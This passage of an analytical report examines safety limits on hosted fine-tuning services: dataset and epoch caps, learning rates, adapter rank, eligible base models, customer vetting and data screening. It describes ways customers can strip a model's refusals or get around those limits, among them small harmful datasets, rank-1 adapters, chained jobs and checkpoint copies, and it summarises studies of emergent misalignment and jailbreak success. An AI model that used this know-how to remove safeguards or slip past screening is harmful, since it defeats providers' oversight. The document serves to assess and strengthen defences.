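A newer result makes that margin look less safe. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion weights. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers brought each model's loss on other medical papers down to that of an unfiltered model. For the largest model, 0.10 million tokens were enough, which is about 400 KB of text, or 200 examples of 500 tokens. A stronger defense, which trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text throughout its original training, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens.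 That is about 8 MB, still under 1% of what fits in Google's file.

*Deep Ignorance* used questions with right answers, such as which mutations researchers had observed in a virus, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next words of a medical paper. That depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can probably pick up quickly. Their models were also very small by commercial standards, so an unfiltered one is easier to match. The higher figure seems the better guide for factual knowledge, but a provider that wants to rely on a dataset cap should test its own model with questions about the facts it is worried about.

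All of this assumes that the base model never had the knowledge. If it did, the provider can train the model to suppress it, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. When Glarou and Jaggi combined their filtering with a common method of suppressing knowledge after training, the data requirement rose only from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens.

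Partially filtering training data may not help much. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model scored about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

The amount of data may not be the main obstacle to improving a model's skills. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried supervised fine-tuning to make gpt-oss better at hacking and found that it did very little. Most of their work used reinforcement training, where the size of a customer's file is a poor measure of how much training takes place, because the model can make many attempts at each task. They also noted that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A cap on file size does not stop a customer who has that expertise and needs only a small, well-made dataset.

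A dataset cap low enough to matter would also hurt ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* tells customers to expect a similar improvement each time they double the number of examples. By that rule, lowering a cap from 500,000 examples to 500 would deprive customers with enough data of about ten such improvements. The cap would mainly affect customers with large datasets, since OpenAI also advises that a small amount of good data is generally more effective than a large amount of poor data.

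Even under a strict cap, a user can still supply missing facts by putting them in the request. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the request included a passage with the answer. A person who already has the right passage gains less from the model, but could still use its help to understand and apply it.

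## Learning rate, batch size and adapter type

Caps on data and epochs limit how many updates a job makes, and the learning rate limits how far each update moves the weights. A customer can make up for a low limit on either one by raising the other.

### A ceiling on movement

The simple rule W ← W − η·g makes a larger move wherever the gradient is larger. Developers of language models normally use Adam, or a variant of it, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight:

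w ← w − η × m / √v

Here w is a single weight, m is a running average of its recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient stays the same from one update to the next, m and √v have the same size and the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the values cancel in m but not in v, and the weight moves less. A sudden jump in the gradient can briefly push a step above η, but as a rule of thumb:

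movement of any weight ≤ learning rate × number of updates

At Nova's default learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a job of 300 updates can move a weight by at most about 0.003. At the maximum rate of 10⁻⁴, 30 updates can move it as far.

AWS does not list the optimizer among Bedrock's settings. If Bedrock uses Adam or a similar optimizer, the measure of push introduced earlier is this ceiling. Extreme settings raise the ceiling to 25 times its default value for Nova and 80 times for Claude 3.

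Warm-up and early stopping also change these ratios on Bedrock. Nova jobs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its set value over 10 updates by default, though customers can choose any number from 0 to 100. If a dataset takes 10 updates per epoch and the rate rises linearly, the 20 updates of a default job have the same ceiling as 15.5 updates at the full default rate. A customer who removes the warm-up and picks the maximum rate and 5 epochs gets 50 updates at ten times the default rate, or about 32 times the default ceiling. For Claude 3, training stops before the set number of epochs if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. Customers can make an early stop less likely by lowering the required improvement to zero and raising the patience setting from 2 to 10.

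The ceiling also assumes that every update moves a weight in the same direction. If the directions were random, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of updates. Nova's extreme, with 2.5 times as many updates at 10 times the rate, would then be 10 × √2.5, or about 16 times its default. Claude 3's, with 40 times as many updates at twice the rate, would be 2 × √40, or about 13 times. Real jobs fall between these cases, so it is unclear which of the two allows more movement relative to its default, especially since smaller batches make successive updates noisier.

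Distance is a poor measure of harm in any case, because it doesn't reflect what the data teaches. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on each of two datasets, using the same settings and the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports. The answers endorsed reckless behavior in one dataset and were safety-conscious in the other. On unrelated questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after training on the reckless data and never after training on the safe data. Yet the safe data had shifted the model's internal activity almost three-quarters as far, as measured along seven traits such as honesty and harmlessness. In a longer test on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the size of the shift wrongly flagged about 69% of the saved checkpoints.

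### Gentler settings on harmless data

Training settings can greatly affect a model's safety even when the data stays the same. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued that poor settings cause much of the safety loss that follows training on harmless data. In their main experiments, they trained all the weights of small open-weight models on Dolly, a public dataset of about 14,000 ordinary instructions and answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 256. They also tried adding up the gradients of several batches before each update, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. They gave models with gentler settings extra epochs so that those models could still learn the task.

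Lower learning rates and larger batches generally left the models safer. The table compares standard settings with the best settings Kim and colleagues found. A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Settings | Complied with direct harmful requests | Complied with jailbreaks | Handled harmless requests well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
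| | best | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| | best | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3-3B | standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| | best | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |

The gains are large on direct requests but much smaller on jailbreaks. All three models also got worse at handling harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so some of the improvement may come from refusing anything suspicious more often. The Llama model scored slightly higher on a separate test of general usefulness with the best settings.

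Kim and colleagues explain the results with a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which refusals survive. They found that this region is narrower than the one in which the model stays useful. When they added random noise to the weights, a standard deviation of 0.004 was enough to eliminate refusals, while usefulness declined only slowly. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight can move by at most 0.004 in 200 updates, and one epoch of Dolly at a batch size of 16 takes about 900 updates. The comparison is rough because noise shifts every weight at random and training doesn't, but it makes it plausible that an ordinary fine-tuning job could damage refusals by accident.

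The basin also helps explain why studies disagree about epochs. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model left the basin early and stayed unsafe however long training continued. Kim and colleagues report that with a lower rate, compliance fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, and usefulness was similar or better. A long job at a low rate can therefore be safer than a short one at a high rate, even if both have the same ceiling.

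*Benign Samples Matter!*, a 2025 study that used harmless examples selected for the damage they do, supports part of this account. It reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 examples, however, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 rather than at the smallest sizes.

The choice of data can also outweigh the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, the model complied with none of the direct harmful requests. By contrast, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes training all of a model's weights on 100 harmless examples. Attacks then succeeded more than 52% of the time, even when the examples were chosen to have gradients that conflicted least with safe behavior. The comparison varied the examples but not the learning rate, so gentler settings might have prevented some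 of the damage.

Hosts can't easily tell which learning rates are gentle. Kim and colleagues' figures apply to training all the weights, and adapters need higher rates. Nova's maximum learning rate is therefore twice the most aggressive rate they tried on Llama-2 if Bedrock trains all the weights, but comparable to their gentlest if it trains an adapter.

### Caps on the learning rate and batch size

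A cap on the learning rate would probably prevent more accidents than attacks. Kim and colleagues tested a ten-example dataset designed to make a model obedient, like the one Qi and colleagues used. The trained model complied with 45.8% of harmful requests under standard settings and with none under the best settings. But an attacker would not choose those settings, and if the host imposed them, the attacker could easily get more updates by copying the examples. More training at a low rate may preserve refusals when the data is harmless, but there is little reason to expect that when every example trains the model to comply.

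A host can change the training procedure instead of capping the learning rate. Kim and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training, which held the model closer to its starting point. Without tuning the other settings, this cut compliance after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 2.7%, with only a small loss of usefulness. Compliance fell to zero for the ten-example dataset. Heavier averaging also eliminated harmful answers after training on Dolly, but the model then learned much less. Because the host controls the training code, it could apply this method to every job without letting customers switch it off. Openly harmful data would be a harder test than either of these datasets.

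Google narrowed the range of learning rates and batch sizes that customers can choose after researchers reported the security weakness described in *Fun-tuning* (2025). The paper argues that such restrictions hurt ordinary developers, who need different learning rates for datasets of different sizes and often get more stable training from low rates.

A high minimum batch size would make fine-tuning less effective, particularly for customers who train adapters. Thinking Machines found that in some cases, increasing the batch size hurts adapter performance more than it hurts full fine-tuning, and that raising the adapter's rank does not help. Both methods learned best with small batches.

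### What an adapter's rank restricts

Full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in any way, while an adapter can only add the scaled product (α/r)BA to it. For an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)B(Ax) to the layer's output. Multiplying by A reduces x to r numbers, and each number sets how much of one fixed column of B the adapter adds. At rank 1, B has only one column, so the input can change only how much of that column is added.

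Rank restricts the variety of changes but not necessarily their size. Each entry of the adapter's change is α/r times a sum of r products, each an entry of B times an entry of A. B starts at zero, so after T updates its entries are no larger than about ηT. As long as A's entries stay near their starting size, a, the most that any one entry of the full matrix can change is

(α/r) × r × ηT × a = α × η × T × a

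The rank cancels out, which matches what Thinking Machines found in practice. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried about a bug in how their code handled the rank. The scaling factor α does not cancel out, and AWS lets customers set it from 16 to 256 for training outside Bedrock, so the ceiling can vary 16-fold.

This depends on the division by r. If a host uses a constant multiplier, the ceiling grows with the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate fell as the rank rose under a constant multiplier, which is consistent with this. Dividing by r may overcorrect, since *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which this scaling shrank the updates at high ranks. If so, a cap on rank would keep customers in the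 range where updates are larger.

Rank also limits how much an adapter can store. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and puts typical training text at roughly 1 bit of information per token. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, enough by these figures to memorize 6 million tokens. A hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each total only 50,000 tokens, so even a cap at rank 1 would leave enough capacity to memorize them.

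Adding a large body of knowledge may take a larger adapter. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 150 million different tokens, which by the same estimate would need an adapter of about rank 25 on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Google's largest adapter size is 16, which is below that if its sizes are ranks. The estimate overstates the rank needed, though, because a model can learn the useful content of a text without memorizing every word. Thinking Machines also found that learning slows when an adapter runs short of capacity but does not stop at a fixed level. Training on 2.09 million tokens overcame Glarou and Jaggi's stronger defense, and that many would fit in an adapter of rank 1.

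Which layers get an adapter can matter more than the adapter's rank. Attention layers relate the words of a text to one another. In Thinking Machines' tests, rank-256 adapters on only these layers learned less than rank-128 adapters on only the other main layers, though both sets had about the same number of weights. A host that allowed adapters only on the attention layers would slow a customer's training, harmful or not.

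Customers lose little from a moderate cap on rank. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 60.4% at rank 1 to 63.2% at rank 16 and 66.9% at rank 512. On an image classification test, accuracy varied by less than a percentage point across the same range.

### Low ranks and safeguards

The main argument for adapters as a safety measure is that they disturb less of what a model already knows. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) measured how far models declined on general tests after training on code or math. After instruction training on code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on these tests, while one with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509. Models with lower-rank adapters forgot less. After training on math, a model with a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as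 a fully fine-tuned one.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that models trained with adapters usually forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when both learn the new task equally well, but found that they forget more at high learning rates. A host that relies on adapters to limit damage therefore also needs to limit the learning rate.

A model can also forget very little general knowledge and still lose its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals while leaving its general ability intact. Kim and colleagues tested refusals directly after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. The model complied with 3.7% of direct harmful requests when trained with an adapter and 16.0% after standard full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with the best settings lowered this to 4.6%, so careful settings gave most of the same protection. Jailbreaks still succeeded 44.4%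 of the time against the model trained with an adapter.

Limiting an adapter to a low rank offers little protection against a customer who wants to remove the safeguards. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity. If that is right, an adapter that can add only one pattern could be enough to suppress them. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs even less capacity than supervised training. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on math problems. It estimated that a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information, about a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter. These experiments rewarded correct answers, but the same reasoning applies to a grader that rewards compliance.

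A rank-1 adapter is also enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. They set α to 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 64 for a rank-32 version, and used twice the learning rate for the rank-1 adapter. By the formula above, these settings make the rank-1 adapter's ceiling eight times as high for the same number of updates. A cap on rank without a cap on α would not have prevented this result.

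Rao and colleagues also found that the effect barely changed how the model answered openly harmful requests. The misbehavior appeared in answers to innocent questions, so it is not evidence that a rank-1 adapter removes refusals. They also questioned how robust the effect is. Models seemed to recover after about 40 good examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

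Two studies that varied the rank found opposite trends. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on several datasets, including flawed code and bad medical advice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The studies counted answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

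| Rank | Drake and Eberstadt | Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | — |
| 4 | — | 7 |
| 8 | 7.4 | — |
| 16 | — | 23 |
| 32 | 5.1 | — |
| 64 | 1.3 | — |
| 128 | — | 29 |

When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same code, the rate was about 0.3%. It stayed near zero across learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one to three epochs, a 15-fold range in the product of the two. Yet full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did. Their explanation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing flawed code, so training strengthens the model's existing general tendency toward bad behavior. With more capacity, they argue, the model learns only the narrow habit.

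The explanation does not cover every case. In the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion version on openly bad medical advice instead of flawed code, it gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. The type of data and the size of the model may account for much of the disagreement with Nghiem and colleagues, who also ran each combination of rank, model and dataset only once.

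Even if Nghiem and colleagues' trend is more typical, a cap on rank would have to be very low to help. At rank 4, 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were misaligned, but 18% of Mistral 7B's were. Llama's figure had reached 27% by rank 16, compared with 33% at rank 128. A provider can't assume that the highest rank it permits is the most dangerous, so it has to test low ranks too, on each base model it offers.

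## Which base models can be tuned, and by whom

Caps on data, epochs, learning rate and adapter size don't prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, so a provider has to assume that a determined customer can do it. The resulting harm depends mostly on the base model's capabilities, which the provider controls by choosing which models customers may tune.

For a base model m, let C(m) be its score on some test of dangerous ability once its refusals are gone, and let G(m) be the most that any permitted job could add to that score. The worst permitted job then scores

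max over eligible m of [C(m) + G(m)]

Suppose a service lets customers fine-tune model A, which scores 20, or model B, which scores 60, and fine-tuning can add at most 5 points to either. The highest score a customer can reach is 65. Stricter settings that cut the maximum gain to 2 points would lower that to 62, while removing B would lower it to 25.

The argument fails if training can add a lot, and on a narrow task it sometimes can. Microsoft AI, which lets customers tune its own recent models, describes a case in which its small coding model, MAI Code 2 Flash, was trained on past fixes for breaches of MISRA, a set of coding rules. The tuned model produced ready-to-merge fixes in 44% of the cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework. This shows that a model's place on the list doesn't strictly limit what it can do after tuning, though not that the small model is better overall,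 since the figure covers only cases where the frontier models had fallen short.

### How much training added to gpt-oss

In an August 2025 study, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate G(m) directly by testing whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

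In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge than a version of o3 that did not refuse, and lower on the other three tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Having several copies of the fine-tuned model vote on each answer did not help.

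For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the model's score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints. The researchers also tried supervised training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

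Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so further training probably had little to add. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and letting the model use a web browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

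A customer who started from the same model on a hosted service would have fewer resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure computing budget. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, although the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model while it worked in a terminal and browsed the web. On Microsoft's service, a customer who writes a grader in code gets one processor core, two minutes and no network access, which is too little to run a realistic hacking exercise. Microsoft is privately testing a grader that runs on the customer's own server, which would loosen these limits. The hosted customer also has to collect the specialist data.

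For these reasons, G(m) for a hosted customer is probably smaller than what OpenAI achieved, at least for a base model trained as much as gpt-oss. But the biology gains came mainly from the two easiest steps, removing refusals and adding a browser. In one case, ten examples were enough to remove most refusals, and a customer can connect a served model to a browser with ordinary software. A provider could therefore get a reasonable first estimate of how dangerous the worst permitted fine-tuning job could be by testing each eligible base model with its refusals removed and good tools attached, before fine-tuning anything for dangerous skills.

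The study has two weaknesses as a general bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered from the original training data might have raised the scores. The result also applies only to models of the same strength as the one they tested. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. If a base model starts above the threshold, a small G(m) does not make tuning safe, because removing the refusals is enough to expose the capability.

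### What the hosts have allowed

OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists no GPT-5 model for fine-tuning, although it recommends GPT-5.6 as the starting point for new work. It lists the GPT-4.1 family for supervised and preference-based training, GPT-4o for supervised training with images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. The eligible versions date from August 2024 to April 2025. No model appears under both supervised and reinforcement training, so a customer could not use supervised examples to weaken a model's refusals and then use reinforcement training to improve its skills.

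OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller "mini" versions and all fine-tuned versions of these models. A model trained on the last permitted day will run for about a week unless the customer arranges dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases.

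In an email to developers, OpenAI said it was closing self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better and prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI said a round of model retirements in 2026 was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model (reproduced in *Deprecation notice*).

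Google, by contrast, has slowly extended tuning to newer models. In spring 2026, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, asking how to migrate, because Google was due to shut the model down in June and offered no tunable Gemini 3 model. By July, Google Cloud's sample tuning jobs used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model. Access to tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was more selective. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dev_Team1 asked Google to approve a project for tuning it. The team could already send the model ordinary requests, but the tuning menu listed only Gemini 2.5 models. The reply referred the team to a sales representative without giving a reason for the restriction or criteria for approval.

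Claude 3 Haiku was the Claude model that customers could tune on Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists its end of life as September 10, 2026, in nine commercial regions, including the main US ones, and in two US government regions. Six other regions followed in November. Fine-tuning stopped earlier, because AWS accepts no new jobs once a model enters its Legacy stage, which Haiku did on March 10 in the regions that closed first. AWS says providers usually retire a version after newer ones become available, but gives no separate reason for Haiku.

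These stages are easy to miss. In May 2026, Sawers still listed Claude on Bedrock as an option for companies that wanted fine-tuning. In July, AWS was still publishing the permitted epochs and learning rates for Claude 3, months after it had stopped accepting jobs in those regions. Llama 3.1 entered the Legacy stage in AWS's US regions on September 30, so customers there can no longer run jobs within its published ranges. An assessor has to check that a model is still eligible before examining its settings.

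Retirement also gives hosted services a safety advantage over open weights. When the host shuts down a base model and its fine-tuned versions, every dangerous variant customers have made stops working, including those nobody detected.

### The same model at a second host

That advantage depends on every host shutting the model down. If two companies offer a provider's models, the permitted range is the union of the two services' ranges:

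P = P₁ ∪ P₂

The worst permitted job is then the worst job that either service permits. Tightening one service, or even closing it, makes that worst case less severe only if the other service does not permit a job that is equally bad.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced that existing customers could keep training OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini until at least the end of September (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). New customers had until March 31 to join, and could bring their training data and existing OpenAI code. Microsoft said it wanted to give customers more "runway" for their applications. By June, it had extended training until at least April 2027.

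davevoutila also wrote that Microsoft would be the only company offering fine-tuning for the two models from April. That seems to have been an overstatement, since OpenAI's list still included GPT-4o, for training with images, after the wind-down began in May.

The table compares the dates. Microsoft's are as of June 2026, and those for Claude 3 Haiku apply to the regions that closed first.

| Host and model | Who can start a job | Training ends | Fine-tuned versions stop |
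|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | active existing customers | January 6, 2027 | January 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o | existing customers | April 1, 2027, or later | October 1, 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4.1 | existing customers | April 14, 2027, or later | October 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-5 | invited customers | February 6, 2027, or later | — |
| AWS Bedrock: Claude 3 Haiku | nobody | March 10, 2026 | September 10, 2026 |

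Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run at Microsoft for nine months after OpenAI switches off its own. The gap is longer for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family. OpenAI scheduled it and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown in October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Microsoft has scheduled its fine-tuned versions to run until October 2027.

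GPT-5 matters more for safety than any of these because it is the most capable. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning for it, but OpenAI never put it on the public list, so anyone relying on OpenAI's documentation alone would have missed it. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 from its own service on December 11, 2026, two months before the earliest date that Microsoft's June schedule allows training to end.

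Hosts also differ in how they let customers tune open-weight models. Google Cloud lets customers choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), and Together AI takes requests for models not on its list through a form. These differences matter less for the worst case, since the weights are public and can be tuned elsewhere.

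Open-weight models also limit how much a closed provider can reduce misuse by letting customers tune only a few models. Thinking Machines sells training on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far newer model than GPT-4.1, and lets customers download the result. Someone looking for a capable model to misuse has little reason to struggle with an old closed one. Keeping a provider's best models off the list prevents them from adding to the risk, but this makes a large difference only if those models are well ahead of the open ones.

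### Successive jobs

Customers can also get past a single service's caps by tuning an already tuned model again. If job i uses learning rate ηᵢ and makes Tᵢ updates, the ceiling on how far any weight can move becomes

total movement ≤ η₁T₁ + η₂T₂ + … + ηₖTₖ

A cap on epochs or on the learning rate limits how much each fine-tuning job can change the model, but not how many jobs a customer can run. The customer has to pay for each job and wait for it to finish, but the datasets that remove refusals are small, so neither the price nor the wait is much of an obstacle.

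A host that keeps a count across fine-tuning jobs has to attach the count to the model and its copies. Microsoft lets customers copy a saved checkpoint to another region, or to another subscription in the same organization, and use it there in a new fine-tuning job. Deleting the original does not affect the copy. If a host kept its count by subscription, the count for a checkpoint copied to another subscription would restart at zero.

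A lifetime cap on updates would also catch ordinary customers. Some retrain the same model again and again as new data arrives, and davevoutila advertised the extension of GPT-4o partly as a chance to do so continuously. The host has a better option, because it holds all the weights and can compare the current model with the original one:

D = ‖Wₖ − W₀‖

Here W₀ is the original base model, Wₖ is the model after k jobs, and D is the distance between them. A limit on D would apply to the finished model however many jobs produced it, and updates that cancel out would not count against the customer. But how far a model has moved is a poor guide to harm. Rerunning the safety tests after every job is a more direct remedy, provided the host compares the results with those of the original base model. If the host compares each model only with the previous one, it can miss a series of small declines.

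The list of eligible models is harder to get around than the numeric caps, because a customer can run successive jobs to move a model further from GPT-4.1, but doing so doesn't turn it into GPT-5.

### Vetting customers

Hosts used to require very little of the people who fine-tuned their models. In August 2024, OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every developer on a paid plan, with a million free training tokens a day for the first month (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). Training on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each for 5 epochs uses 250,000 tokens, so the free allowance would have covered four such jobs a day. OpenAI relied on automated safety tests of the fine-tuned models and on monitoring of their use.

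Access to GPT-5 is much narrower. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning for it had become a regular product with a service guarantee, but customers need approval. They can apply through the model catalog or their Microsoft account team. Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's technical guide sets out what an applicant has to prove, so outsiders can't tell whether approval involves a check for misuse or is mainly a decision about which customers to serve.

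Limiting tuning to existing customers is a weaker filter. OpenAI's rules since May 2026 select for organizations that have tuned a model in the past and recently used a tuned model. This keeps out people who later become interested in misuse and have no existing account to use. It doesn't stop a malicious customer who joined early, and it makes old accounts more valuable to steal.

Some providers already vet customers for access to models with looser safeguards. Google allows Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, described in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, only for defensive security work it has approved. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, also available on Google Cloud, lets verified organizations use certain Claude models for security work. Both programs control model use, not training, but a host could vet customers for fine-tuning in the same way. It might let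 every customer tune older base models with conservative settings, and let verified organizations tune stronger models or use a wider range of settings. Hosts that already raise quotas for individual customers could use the same process to grant this access.

Vetting limits who can run the most harmful permitted job but doesn't make the job less harmful. In the hypothetical service described at the start, 0.1% of jobs use the combination that scores 80. If vetting excludes nine in ten of the customers who run those jobs, the maximum stays at 80 and the average over all jobs falls only from about 2.6 to 2.5, even though the service produces a tenth as many of its most dangerous models. Neither score reflects most of that benefit, so a provider that relies on vetting needs a separate estimate of how many bad customers get through.

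A provider that vets its fine-tuning customers also needs other protection against accidents. An honest company can weaken a model's refusals by training on harmless data. If an approved customer puts the tuned model behind a public chatbot, people the provider hasn't vetted can send it requests.

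## Data screening and checks on finished models

Hosts check fine-tuning jobs as well as customers, so they permit fewer jobs than the available settings would allow. A host can reject a job because of its data, even if the job stays within every limit on epochs, learning rate and base model. The host can also refuse to serve the finished model. Once a model is in use, filters can reduce the harm it does, H(x), by blocking some of its answers.

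### From upload to deployment

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often the model's answers fall into the same four categories. A model that exceeds the acceptable rate can't be deployed. A customer whose job fails either check learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing for the job.

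Customers cannot change the thresholds for these checks, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on a model in use. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft's support forum for help with such a case. Ayala's organization had that permission and was building a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The job failed because the data contained violent examples, which the classifier needed. The check may have worked as designed, since it screens the data's content regardless of the customer's purpose.

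OpenAI screens a training file when the customer starts a job, not at upload, and a file that passes once can be used in later jobs without delay. In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI also screens the test file. But OpenAI can learn little from a file of questions about which answers the customer's grader will reward, so the check before a model is released matters more for this method. That check also covers models from paused jobs, so a customer can't avoid it by stopping training early.

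When OpenAI rejects a file, it tells the customer that the file contains "too many examples that violate" its usage policies or tries to create outputs that do. The wording implies that the screen tolerates a few bad examples. The screen also differs from OpenAI's public moderation tool and may be stricter. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported running every example through the public tool, which flagged almost nothing, before the service rejected the file. This difference frustrates honest customers, but it also makes it harder for dishonest ones to test in advance whether a file will pass.

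OpenAI's release check covers 13 categories. Three concern hate and harassment, two self-harm, two sexual content and two sensitive data. The others are violence, propaganda, illicit acts and prohibited advice. Each category has its own threshold, and customers can see the results.

A customer's log from February 2026, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows that the service trained the model for about 47 minutes and saved it before starting the safety test. The test failed with internal errors, and the service marked the job as failed after the third attempt. Other customers with unrelated datasets reported the same problem. In this incident, at least, the fault in the check blocked harmless models rather than letting untested ones through.

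Amazon Bedrock checks customization jobs against a model provider's own rules. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs whose materials may conflict with Anthropic's terms, and directs the customer to support. Anthropic can't see customers' data on Bedrock, so it depends on AWS to run this kind of check.

### What the categories leave out

None of Microsoft's four categories covers biological, chemical or cyber capability. OpenAI's nearest category, "illicit", covers instructions for illegal acts, and OpenAI's example is how to shoplift. The "advice" category might cover weapons too, but OpenAI defines it only as advice that violates its policies. Even a weapons category would mainly test whether the model is willing to help, so it would miss a gain in laboratory skill or a change in general behavior.

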